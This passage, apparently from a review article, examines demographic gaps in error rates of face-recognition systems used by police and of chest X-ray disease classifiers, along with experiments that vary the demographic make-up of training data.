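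False matches occur even with excellent photos, when an algorithm gives pairs of strangers in one group higher similarity scores than pairs of strangers in another. NIST says this can happen if the first group was under-represented in the training data.

NIST's tests cannot confirm that explanation, because most companies keep their training sets secret and NIST runs the algorithms as it receives them. The nearest substitute for knowing the training data is knowing where the developer is based. Besides the 2019 result, FAS describes a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian ones. These findings are good evidence that East Asian faces are not inherently harder for algorithms to tell apart, but weaker evidence that training data explains the difference. A Chinese company probably has more East Asian photos to train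 on, but it also has more reason to test its product on East Asian customers and fix the errors it finds.

FAS looked at leading developers that had submitted several versions of their algorithms to NIST since 2018, and found that the gaps had shrunk for some and grown for others. Smaller gaps are clearly achievable, but here too outsiders can't tell whether a company achieved them with new photos, a new training method or something else.

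### Tests of police systems in the UK

British police search the Police National Database, a national system for sharing intelligence between forces (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025). The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test the database's face-search software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

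NPL used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It added about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers from six combinations of sex and ethnicity, to make a database. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the right person was in the database, and the software ranked that person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the person was absent, so anyone the software returned above the threshold was a false positive:

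| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so breaking the results down by ethnicity but not sex would have hidden most of the problem. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed more matches for some groups than for others. It found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people.

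A false positive mainly harms the person whose photo is already in the database, who may become a suspect. NPL therefore also counted which groups appeared at the top of the results. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, 37% of the wrong top candidates were Black women and 4% were White men. When NPL reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, the share of Black women fell to 9% and that of White men rose to 29%. The mix of people the police search for can therefore affect who is wrongly matched more than the algorithm's differences in error rates between groups.

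False matches are harder to avoid in the real police database than in the test because the database is much larger. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that it holds more than 19 million custody photos, about a hundred times as many as NPL used, and each extra photo is another chance of a false match. They also report that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version had produced fewer potential suspects. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version NPL tested dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated the software several times since.

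NPL ran the same test on the algorithm chosen for a new national matching service. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors of either kind for any group at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale. NPL then loosened the threshold until 5% of searches gave a false positive. The false-positive rate differed significantly only by age, at 2.8% for people aged 42 to 76 and 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29. With a much stricter threshold, the software found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. Both algorithms were tested on the same people and photos, so the difference in racial gaps must come from the software.

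A perfect score on 401 people is still limited evidence. The volunteers included 60 Black women, who would account for about 590 of the searches for absent people if those searches were spread evenly. Even if the 590 searches were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%. Repeated searches for the same 60 women are far from independent, so the true rate could be higher.

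The small sample matters even more because NPL counts a system as equitable if the gaps between groups are not statistically significant. This makes a test with fewer people easier to pass. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people. NPL considered this gap too small for the test to find significant, but it would affect many people in a system that runs thousands of searches. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require enough volunteers to rule out a larger one.

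Live face recognition software compares passers-by on video with a watchlist. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software that Essex Police uses. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the software correctly identified 89% of people on the watchlist. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* says that NPL examined thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 photos, and that the demographic gaps at 55 and 63 were not significant. It does not say whether the gaps at 50 were significant.

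Essex Police (2026) compared this result with a separate Cambridge study. In both, the software was better at recognising Black men on a watchlist than anyone else, but only the Cambridge study found the difference statistically significant. This pattern is the reverse of the Cognitec result at 0.90, where the software missed Black people most often.

### Absolute and relative gaps

Defenders of the technology reply that a large ratio between two tiny error rates has little practical importance. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US technology think tank ITIF, picks out 17 of the best algorithms in the 2019 evaluation. These failed to match at most 0.49% of Black women and 0.85% of white men. Parker adds that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the mugshots. In one of Parker's examples, the false match rate for Black women was ten times the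 rate for white men, but still only 0.1%.

ITIF's figures are about false non-matches, for which Grother and colleagues had never found large gaps. Parker addresses false matches, but 1% is not a low rate for them, because it is more than 300 times the overall rate at which NIST sets its thresholds. Parker also says the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups, but Grother and colleagues used that word for false positives in certain one-to-many algorithms, not for the best algorithms in general. In the March 2025 figures, even the most accurate one-to-one algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons.

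A small false match rate matters more when a system makes more comparisons. When a phone checks one face, a rate of 0.1% is a minor risk. In a police search for a Black woman among photos of 10,000 Black women, the same rate would wrongly flag ten people as possible suspects on average. The rate for white men is a tenth of that, so a search for a white man among 10,000 white men would wrongly flag one. Police can set a stricter threshold, and Parker is right that a search among the 250 passengers on a flight carries much less risk.

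Parker also argues, following Grother and colleagues, that gaps in false positives don't matter when investigators use no threshold and always review a fixed number of candidates. Every search then returns a list of the same length, but some groups can still appear among the wrong candidates more often than others. In NPL's test without a threshold, 20% of the wrong top candidates were Black women and 13% were White men, although each group had equal shares of the searches and of the custody photos. This imbalance is much smaller than the one with a threshold of 0.70.

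The ratio between two groups' error rates can also shrink while the difference between them grows. In the Cognitec test, the false positive rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for White people at a threshold of 0.80, ten times at 0.75 and four times at 0.70. Over the same thresholds, the difference grew from about 5 percentage points to 21 and then 39. The 0.70 threshold is therefore the fairest of the three by ratio, but it would put by far the most Black people under suspicion. The ratio of 140 is also very uncertain, because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself.

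FAS reports that the false non-match rate of the best one-to-one algorithms fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, to 0.13%. Lower error rates shrink the absolute gaps between demographic groups even if the ratios stay the same. A twofold difference would matter little if two groups had error rates of one and two in a billion.

FAS argues that it is too early to assume that gaps between groups stay small on harder photos. The system that did best on mugshots missed about one match in 500 on those photos, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk photos with visa photos. Crime-scene footage is usually worse than either. If the ratios between groups' error rates stay constant as photos get worse, the small absolute gaps in NIST's tests would become large ones in police work. Some evidence suggests that the ratios grow, but there is no large collection of surveillance images with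 reliable demographic labels to test this.

By March 2026, FAS had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. In 2020, Parker had written that US police had used the technology for over a decade without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. Christopher Gatlin, one of the people wrongfully arrested, spent 17 months in jail after police ran a search with a grainy picture of a partly covered face. They had no corroborating evidence against him, so better software might not have prevented the arrest. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of unequal false match rates from the effects of whom the police search for and whose photos they hold.

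## Tests of chest radiograph classifiers on different patient groups

Researchers who test chest X-ray classifiers usually also train them, using a public dataset without changing its demographic make-up. They therefore know how many images of each group the classifier was trained on, which NIST does not know for the face-recognition algorithms it tests. But each dataset has only one demographic make-up, and its groups also differ in age, health and the diseases they have.

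### Gaps in the share of cases found

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, trained the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a merged set of all three with 707,626 images. They chose one threshold per label for all patients, then compared the groups' true positive rates. The table gives the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, averaged over the labels, in percentage points:

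| Training and test data | Sex | Age | Race | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 19.0 | 41.3 | no records | no records |
| CheXpert | 6.2 | 27.0 | no records | no records |
| MIMIC-CXR | 7.2 | 24.5 | 22.6 | 10.0 |
| All three merged | 4.5 | 21.5 | no records | no records |

In MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had a below-median rate for 9 of 13 labels, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had a below-median rate for 10. Women had a lower rate than men for 10 of the 13 labels. In the other collections, women had the lower rate for 7 of 13 labels in CheXpert, 8 of 14 in ChestX-ray14 and 4 of 7 in the merged set. These counts are almost even, although the researchers describe women as the less favoured sex in every collection.

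Chance probably inflates the gaps for age and race, because some of those groups are tiny. Native Americans account for 0.29% of the MIMIC-CXR images with a recorded race, or about 80 test images, so a disease that appears on a tenth of them would have eight cases. In ChestX-ray14, the age gap for emphysema is 100 points, which means the classifier found every case in one age band and none in another. The published confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from small groups, since they come from five training runs tested on the same patients.

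The merged data had the smallest gaps, and the researchers suggest that combining data from several hospitals reduces bias from how each one collects it. However, the merged set has only the eight labels that all three collections share. Average AUC was 0.834 for MIMIC-CXR and 0.859 for the merged set, but the MIMIC-CXR classifier averaged 0.858 on those eight labels. The merged set also lacks the label with the largest sex gap in MIMIC-CXR. The smaller gaps could therefore come partly from dropping difficult labels. Testing both classifiers on the same images and labels would show whether they do.

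The researchers also tested whether the gaps were related to group size. For each group, they correlated its gap on each label with its share of the patients who have that label. They concluded that gap and share are not significantly correlated, and that adding patients from a group may not be enough to close its gap. But 6 of the 33 correlations were significant even after a strict correction for multiple tests, and most of the 33 were positive. With 14 labels, a correlation had to exceed about 0.76 to be significant after the correction, so a moderate one would not have counted.

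Even a strong correlation would not show that having few cases from a group causes the gaps in true positive rate. A group may have a large share of a disease's cases because the disease is common in that group, and higher prevalence can by itself raise the true positive rate.

### Sick patients labelled as healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used nearly the same networks to compare underdiagnosis rates. Their main concern was triage, where a patient whom the program considers healthy may wait longer for a doctor. The groups with the highest rates were:

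| Training and test data | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | women | under 20 |
| CheXpert | women | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | men | over 80 |
| All three merged | women | under 20 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the rates were also higher for Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so group size alone does not explain the differences.

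ChestX-ray14 may differ because it comes from a research hospital. Its "no finding" label also rules out a different list of diseases. The result for people over 80 is very uncertain because the researchers cite only 37 test images for it.

Groups with high underdiagnosis rates generally had low rates of the opposite error, reporting disease in a healthy patient. The researchers took this as evidence that the classifier's errors for these groups were skewed towards "healthy", not just more frequent. This interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what causes the skew.

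The ranking changed when the researchers measured what share of the patients labelled healthy were ill. That share was lower for women and younger people. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and a classifier labels 60 of them and 600 of the healthy patients as having no finding. The underdiagnosis rate is 20%, but only 9% of the patients labelled healthy are ill. Now suppose 800 of 1,000 older patients are ill, and the classifier labels 80 of them and 140 of the healthy patients as having no finding. The underdiagnosis rate is only 10%, but 36% of the patients labelled healthy are ill.

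Underdiagnosis rates can also differ between groups because their sick patients have different diseases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that lung lesions were more common among underdiagnosed patients than among sick patients in general, while effusions were less common. For example, a classifier might give "no finding" to 30% of patients with a lesion and 5% of patients with an effusion. If a fifth of one group's sick patients have lesions and the rest have effusions, the group's underdiagnosis rate is 10%. If three fifths of another group's sick patients have lesions and the rest have effusions, its rate is 20%, even though the classifier misses each disease at the same rate in both groups.

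### The dispute over the cause

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that doctors underdiagnose some groups, that the labels inherit these errors and that the classifier amplifies them. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the study could not establish this because its test labels have the same errors as its training labels.

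For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 women in a test set have a disease, but their doctors missed 50 of them, so only 150 are labeled as having it. A classifier that repeats the doctors' errors matches the labels exactly, so its measured underdiagnosis rate is zero, although the true rate is 25%. A classifier that finds all 200 also has a measured rate of zero, but it looks less accurate because the 50 cases the doctors missed are counted as false alarms.

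This objection is correct about what the labels can reveal, but it doesn't explain the gaps in the study. If the classifier had been accurate and the doctors' labels had missed disease, the underdiagnosed groups would have had more findings counted as false alarms, but they had fewer. That pattern would fit a classifier that amplified the doctors' underdiagnosis by also missing disease in patients whom the doctors had diagnosed correctly. It would also fit differences in age and disease between the groups.

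Bernhardt and colleagues' other explanation is that some groups receive a given label more often than others. In CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and 14% to 21% of women under 40. If a classifier has learned this difference and uses one threshold for everyone, it will miss a larger share of ill young people than of ill older people.

The remedy for unequal error rates between groups depends on the cause. Developers can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds if the groups differ in age or disease prevalence but the labels are right. If the labels are wrong for some groups, Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

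Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and the original researchers answered both letters. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, an article in the magazine *The Pathologist*, that the researchers agreed with several points, including the effect of prevalence and the problems with software-generated labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such classifiers.

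Their original paper had already argued that unequal prevalence does not excuse unequal underdiagnosis. If a classifier misses more sick Black patients because a disease is rarer among Black people, those patients are still worse off. That is a good reason to measure the gap and try to close it, whatever its cause. The researchers were also wary of setting a separate threshold for each group, because thresholds for small groups would be imprecise and equal underdiagnosis rates could come with large gaps in false alarms.

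A later check confirms that the labels contain many errors. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to review 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels in each dataset. They disagreed with 15% to 25% of the "no finding" labels, though each of these figures comes from only 20 images. In CheXpert, the original report supported the radiologists in 64 of the 70 cases where they disagreed with the label, so the labelling software probably caused most of the errors. The dispute depends on whether error rates differ between demographic groups, which Rafferty and Rajan did not examine.

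### Matching patients before comparing them

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tried to remove the differences in age and disease from the comparison. The team, which included all three writers of the first letter, used a method called test-set resampling:

1. Train a classifier on the collection as it is and hold back a test set.
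2. Choose a common target for the racial groups, with equal numbers of images, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease.
3. Draw images at random from each group until it meets the target. An image can be drawn more than once.
4. Run the same classifier on the new test set, with one threshold for everyone, and compare the gaps with those in the original test set.

If 40% of a group's images show people under 50 and the target is 30%, for example, the draw picks those images less often. Glocker and colleagues used thresholds with an overall false positive rate of 20%. For "no finding", this is the underdiagnosis rate. The results for Black and White patients were (in percent):

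| | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, matched | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate, Black | 23 | 20 | 25 | 21 |
| Underdiagnosis rate, White | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Effusions found, Black | 71 | 72 | 79 | 80 |
| Effusions found, White | 77 | 78 | 84 | 85 |

Matching removed the underdiagnosis gap in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR. It must have done so by changing the patients' ages or the mix of diseases among the images with disease. The underdiagnosis rate is calculated only from those images, so changing the share of "no finding" images cannot have narrowed the gap by itself.

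Matching the test images barely changed the gap in effusion detection. The classifier also produced fewer false positives for Black patients, so it gave them lower effusion scores overall. This may come from the training data, which matching the test images does not change. Effusion labels are rarer among Black patients than among White patients in both CheXpert (33% against 41%) and MIMIC-CXR (16% against 27%).

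To check the role of training, Glocker and colleagues tested each classifier on the collection it had not been trained on. The gaps stayed about the same, which they took as a sign that the make-up of the test sets caused them. This is weak evidence, because in both collections Black patients have fewer effusions and more "no finding" labels, so training on either one could teach a classifier the same tendency.

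Resampling also makes the results look more precise than they are. CheXpert's test set has 312 "no finding" images of Black patients, and the classifier labelled 84% of them correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 88%. After resampling, the share labelled correctly was 81% and the interval narrowed to 80% to 82%. Drawing the same images repeatedly adds no new patients, so the uncertainty is still about four points either way.

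In MIMIC-CXR, the matched figures suggest that the classifier treats Black and White patients of similar age and health almost equally when it rules out disease. But a hospital's patients are not matched, so if it used this classifier on people like those in the original test set, it would still send home a larger share of its sick Black patients than of its sick White patients.

### Classifiers built on foundation models

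Many developers now adapt a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, to their own tasks. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Its owners let outsiders obtain the numbers it computes for an image, but not change the network. The researchers trained three small classifiers on those numbers for CheXpert images and compared them with an ordinary network trained on the same images, using matched test sets.

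Performance here means the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For "no finding", the three classifiers scored 7% to 8% lower for women than their average across all groups. For effusions, they scored 11% to 12% below average for Black patients. The ordinary network had smaller gaps in the 2023 study's published results, scoring about 3% below average for women and about 5% below for Black patients. It was also more accurate overall.

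This result is a good reason for caution at hospitals that plan to use this foundation model, but it does not show that foundation models are generally more biased. The researchers could adjust every part of the ordinary network to CheXpert, but only the last part of the foundation model's classifiers. That difference alone could have made those classifiers worse, especially for some groups.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, can also have large gaps in error rates between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the two groups differ greatly in how often they are ill and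 which illnesses they have, so the gap includes the effects that matching is meant to remove.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared nine foundation models on 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. They trained simple classifiers for ten findings and measured AUC for White, Black, Asian and other patients. The gap between the best and worst group on each finding averaged 0.069, but each group's average AUC across all findings was between 0.752 and 0.767. The overall averages were closer because the classifiers did worst on different groups for different findings, partly by chance in the smaller groups.

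Kim and colleagues then removed the part of each model's output from which a simple formula could predict race. For the six models they tested this way, the average gap barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070. A more complex program could still predict race from what remained, with an AUC of 0.91. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) had linked such gaps to the demographic information that disease classifiers pick up from X-rays. The newer result suggests that deleting this information won't easily close the gaps, but it doesn't rule out the link, because the deletion was incomplete.

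### Results by sex and age compared with group shares

Rafferty and Rajan also trained classifiers for six labels on three collections with age and sex records. They found better results for men and for people aged 40 to 64, and concluded that performance "aligns closely" with each group's share of the training data. The figures for sex do not support this:

| Collection | Women's share of images | AUC, women | AUC, men |
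|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 34.4% | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 45.4% | 0.901 | 0.933 |
| PadChest | 52.9% | 0.913 | 0.958 |

Most PadChest images are of women, but the classifier still performed better on men. The gap was also larger than in ChestX-ray14, where women are a minority. If group shares determined the results, PadChest should have had a small gap in favour of women.

For age, the explanation works in two of the three collections. The table gives the AUC for each age group, with its share of the images in brackets:

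| Collection | Under 40 | 40–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.597 (19.1%) | 0.883 (48.6%) | 0.746 (32.3%) |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.851 (31.8%) | 0.938 (56.3%) | 0.612 (11.9%) |
| PadChest | 0.682 (6.3%) | 0.966 (31.1%) | 0.824 (62.6%) |

In CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, results were better for age groups with more images. PadChest has twice as many images of people aged 65 and over as of people aged 40 to 64, but AUC was much lower for the older group. Older people's X-rays may be harder to read because they more often show several conditions at once, and more training images would not necessarily fix that.

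Some of these figures are also very uncertain. Rafferty and Rajan used only X-rays taken from behind the patient, which left 48 pneumothorax images in PadChest. About five of them would be in the test set, split among three age groups, yet the AUC for pneumothorax has a weight of one sixth in each group's average.

In a 2023 study that used far more CheXpert images, Glocker and colleagues found almost no difference in AUC between the sexes, although only 41% of the images were of women. AUC for "no finding" was 0.87 for both sexes, and AUC for effusion was 0.87 for women and 0.86 for men. In MIMIC-CXR, AUC was slightly higher for women than for men on both labels. The sex gap that Rafferty and Rajan found in CheXpert may therefore depend on their choice of labels and images, or on their much smaller test set of about 1,400 images.

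### Explanations that these tests cannot separate

Black patients account for 7% of the CheXpert images that Glocker and colleagues used. They are also several years younger than White patients on average and have effusions less often. A classifier trained on these images learns from all of these differences at once, so comparing its errors between groups cannot show how much of a gap comes from the small number of images and how much from differences in age and effusion rate.

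MIMIC-CXR includes race and insurance data only for patients who were admitted to intensive care at some point, so comparisons by race and insurance leave out about 100,000 images of people who came only to the emergency department. The gap in classifier errors between groups could be larger or smaller among very sick patients than among everyone who has an X-ray.

Resampling can match patients only on characteristics that the dataset records. After matching, the CheXpert classifier detected 78% of effusions in White patients and 72% in Black patients. A difference in effusion size could explain this gap. If the classifier detected 90% of large effusions and 60% of small ones regardless of race, and 60% of White patients' effusions were large compared with 40% of Black patients', the overall rates would be 78% and 72%. Training on too few Black patients could produce the same gap, and resampling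 cannot separate the two explanations because CheXpert's labels do not record effusion size.

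## Experiments that change the make-up of face training sets

Several teams have trained the same face-recognition network on datasets with different demographic mixes to test whether imbalance causes unequal errors. Leaving a group out of the training data usually made the network much worse at recognising that group, but accuracy usually still differed between groups when each had an equal share of the data.

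### Varying the share of women

Albiero and colleagues trained a 50-layer network 42 times to test whether a shortage of women in training data explains why face recognition usually works better on men. They used two datasets, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2, and three loss functions, the formulas that score a network's mistakes during training. Softmax loss is standard, triplet loss compares three photos at a time, and combined margin loss, a relative of ArcFace, pushes different people's embeddings further apart.

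The researchers used seven training sets from each collection. One was the full collection, and another was a balanced version made by removing men at random. The other five had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, and each contained 3,477 people if drawn from VGGFace2 or 22,499 if drawn from MS1MV2. The researchers tested every network on mugshot-style photos of Caucasians and of African Americans, on high-quality photos taken at the University of Notre Dame, and on IJB-B, a set of celebrity images and videos from the web.

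With the large balanced sets, the networks recognised men better than women in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a tie at 0.01%, from a network that failed completely on IJB-B. Training only on men gave the best results for men in 20 of 24 cases, but training only on women gave the best results for women in just 6 by the researchers' count, or 5 according to their tables. The networks usually recognised women better when the training set included some men.

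The most accurate combination was MS1MV2 with combined margin loss. On the mugshots, it wrongly rejected these shares of true matches (in percent):

| Women in training set | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.09 | 2.29 | 5.21 | 1.65 |
| 75% | 1.41 | 2.43 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 2.55 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 3.49 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
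| 0% | 0.50 | 5.06 | 0.19 | 2.12 |

The balance of men and women in the training set affects error rates most when one sex is left out. Compared with training on equal shares of each, removing all the men made the error rate for Caucasian men 12 times as high, and removing all the women doubled the rate for Caucasian women. The changes were much smaller when women made up between 25% and 75% of the training set.

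With this combination, the gap was smallest at 75% women on all four tests. But for Caucasians, the gap narrowed between 50% and 75% women mostly because men's error rate rose by 0.65 percentage points, while women's fell by only 0.12. For African Americans, women's results improved more than men's worsened. On IJB-B, the gap at 75% women was still 14 points.

Balancing a collection by deleting men can also raise the error rate for women. The full MS1MV2 collection is mostly male, and a network trained on it wrongly rejected 0.61% of true matches for Caucasian women. After the researchers deleted about 37,000 men, the rate rose to 0.91%. When they used softmax loss instead, the balanced collection gave better results than the full one for both sexes on every test. The benefit of balancing therefore depends on the loss function as well as on who is in the data.

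All these error rates are for a false match rate of 0.001%, and the researchers compared men only with men and women only with women. They don't state whether they used one threshold for both sexes or a separate one for each, but they seem to have set separate thresholds that gave each sex a 0.001% false match rate. If so, the table shows how well a network separates faces within each sex. At an airport gate with one threshold for everyone, part of the women's disadvantage would appear as extra false matches instead.

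The researchers trained each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The error rate for African American women, for example, goes down, up, down and up again as the share of women falls.

### Varying the mix of racial groups

Gwilliam and colleagues ran a similar experiment on race. They drew 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and tested the networks on pairs of photos from RFW. They defined bias as the variance of accuracy across the four groups:

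variance = ¼ Σ (group's accuracy − average accuracy)²

These are some of their results with ArcFace (accuracy in percent):

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| African only | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
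| Caucasian only | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| Indian only | 58.4 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Asian only | 55.7 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 14.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

Training on African faces alone gave higher average accuracy and lower variance in accuracy between groups than training on equal shares of each group. Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that balancing the groups in the training set is neither necessary nor sufficient for balanced results.

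Variance in accuracy between groups is a poor guide to which training set is best, because it falls when a network gets worse at recognising the group it handles best. The mixture of 25% African and 75% Asian faces had the lowest variance of all 89, but it gave lower accuracy for every group than the balanced set did, including a drop of 8.6 percentage points for Caucasians.

Small differences in variance are also unreliable. Among the mixtures in which every group had between 23% and 30% of the people, the variance ranged from 8.2 to 14.3 without a clear pattern. When the researchers trained networks on single groups five times each, accuracy typically varied by about half a point. If the balanced network had been half a point less accurate on Caucasian faces, its variance would have been 12.1 instead of 13.5.

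The networks were also weak, partly because each was trained on only 90,000 images. Most scored near 75% on RFW's pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Networks this inaccurate may respond differently to the make-up of their training data than networks accurate enough for commercial use.

Another experiment suggests that the photos themselves distorted the results. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, also trained ArcFace networks on single groups from BUPT-Balancedface and tested them on RFW. The table shows both teams' accuracy after training on about 7,000 people from one group, with Gwilliam and colleagues' figure first and Kolla and Savadamuthu's second:

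| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 / 89.8 | 75.0 / 78.8 | 82.4 / 86.8 | 80.9 / 86.2 |
| Asian | 58.6 / 71.3 | 71.8 / 89.2 | 68.7 / 81.2 | 66.5 / 79.7 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 / 74.5 | 76.4 / 77.7 | 89.1 / 92.4 | 81.2 / 84.3 |
| Indian | 61.2 / 73.9 | 68.5 / 78.4 | 73.7 / 83.9 | 75.8 / 88.4 |

Gwilliam and colleagues found that training on Asian faces was worse for recognising Asian faces than training on African or Caucasian faces, whereas Kolla and Savadamuthu found that it was by far the best. The two teams' results differ by 10 to 17 points for networks trained on Asian or Indian faces, but by only 1 to 5 points for those trained on African or Caucasian faces.

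The likely reason is that the teams prepared the images differently. Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face, while Gwilliam and colleagues describe only resizing. Faces fill more of the picture in the Asian and Indian training photos than in RFW, so a network trained on uncropped photos would learn from faces at the wrong scale. Half of Gwilliam and colleagues' balanced training set came from those two groups, which probably put it at a disadvantage against the African set. Their result is therefore weak evidence that African faces make better training data in general.

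### What happens when a group is missing

Kolla and Savadamuthu also trained networks on every combination of two and three groups and on all four. Comparing the four-group network with the three-group ones shows the cost of leaving a group out:

| Group left out | Its accuracy with all four groups | Its accuracy when left out | Average loss for the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.9% | 83.1% | 1.1 points |
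| Asian | 94.4% | 85.6% | 0.9 points |
| Caucasian | 97.0% | 92.1% | 0.8 points |
| Indian | 95.5% | 92.1% | 0.3 points |

Leaving out a group also makes the training set a quarter smaller, but accuracy fell only slightly for the other groups, so size explains little of the left-out group's loss. This is good evidence that the make-up of training data affects accuracy. The results also show that networks transfer what they learn unevenly: accuracy fell by 11.8 points for Africans when they were left out, but by only 3.4 points for Indians when they were, perhaps because the network learned useful features from the other three groups.

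These accuracies use the best threshold for each group, so they understate the harm. A network trained on Caucasians and Indians averages 88.3% across the four groups with separate thresholds but 84.7% with a shared one. For the network trained on all four groups, sharing a threshold lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Kolla and Savadamuthu measured bias by the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups, which was 1.13 points after training on all four groups and 4.70 after training on African faces alone. By this measure, African-only training is much more biased than balanced training, the opposite of what Gwilliam and colleagues found. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the balanced set had four times as many people. Leaving Caucasians out of the training set lowered the standard deviation slightly, to 1.10, but also lowered accuracy for every group, so the standard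 deviation, like variance, can improve when a network gets worse.

The number of photos per person also affects accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group and ten images of each person, then enlarged one group by half, adding either five more images of each person or 1,250 new people. With one exception, adding images of the same people raised accuracy more than adding new people. Extra images of the same Caucasian people helped with African faces almost as much as with Caucasian ones. Results for a small group can therefore improve without adding people from that group, at least when a network has few images of each person.

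### Balanced data compared with larger unbalanced data

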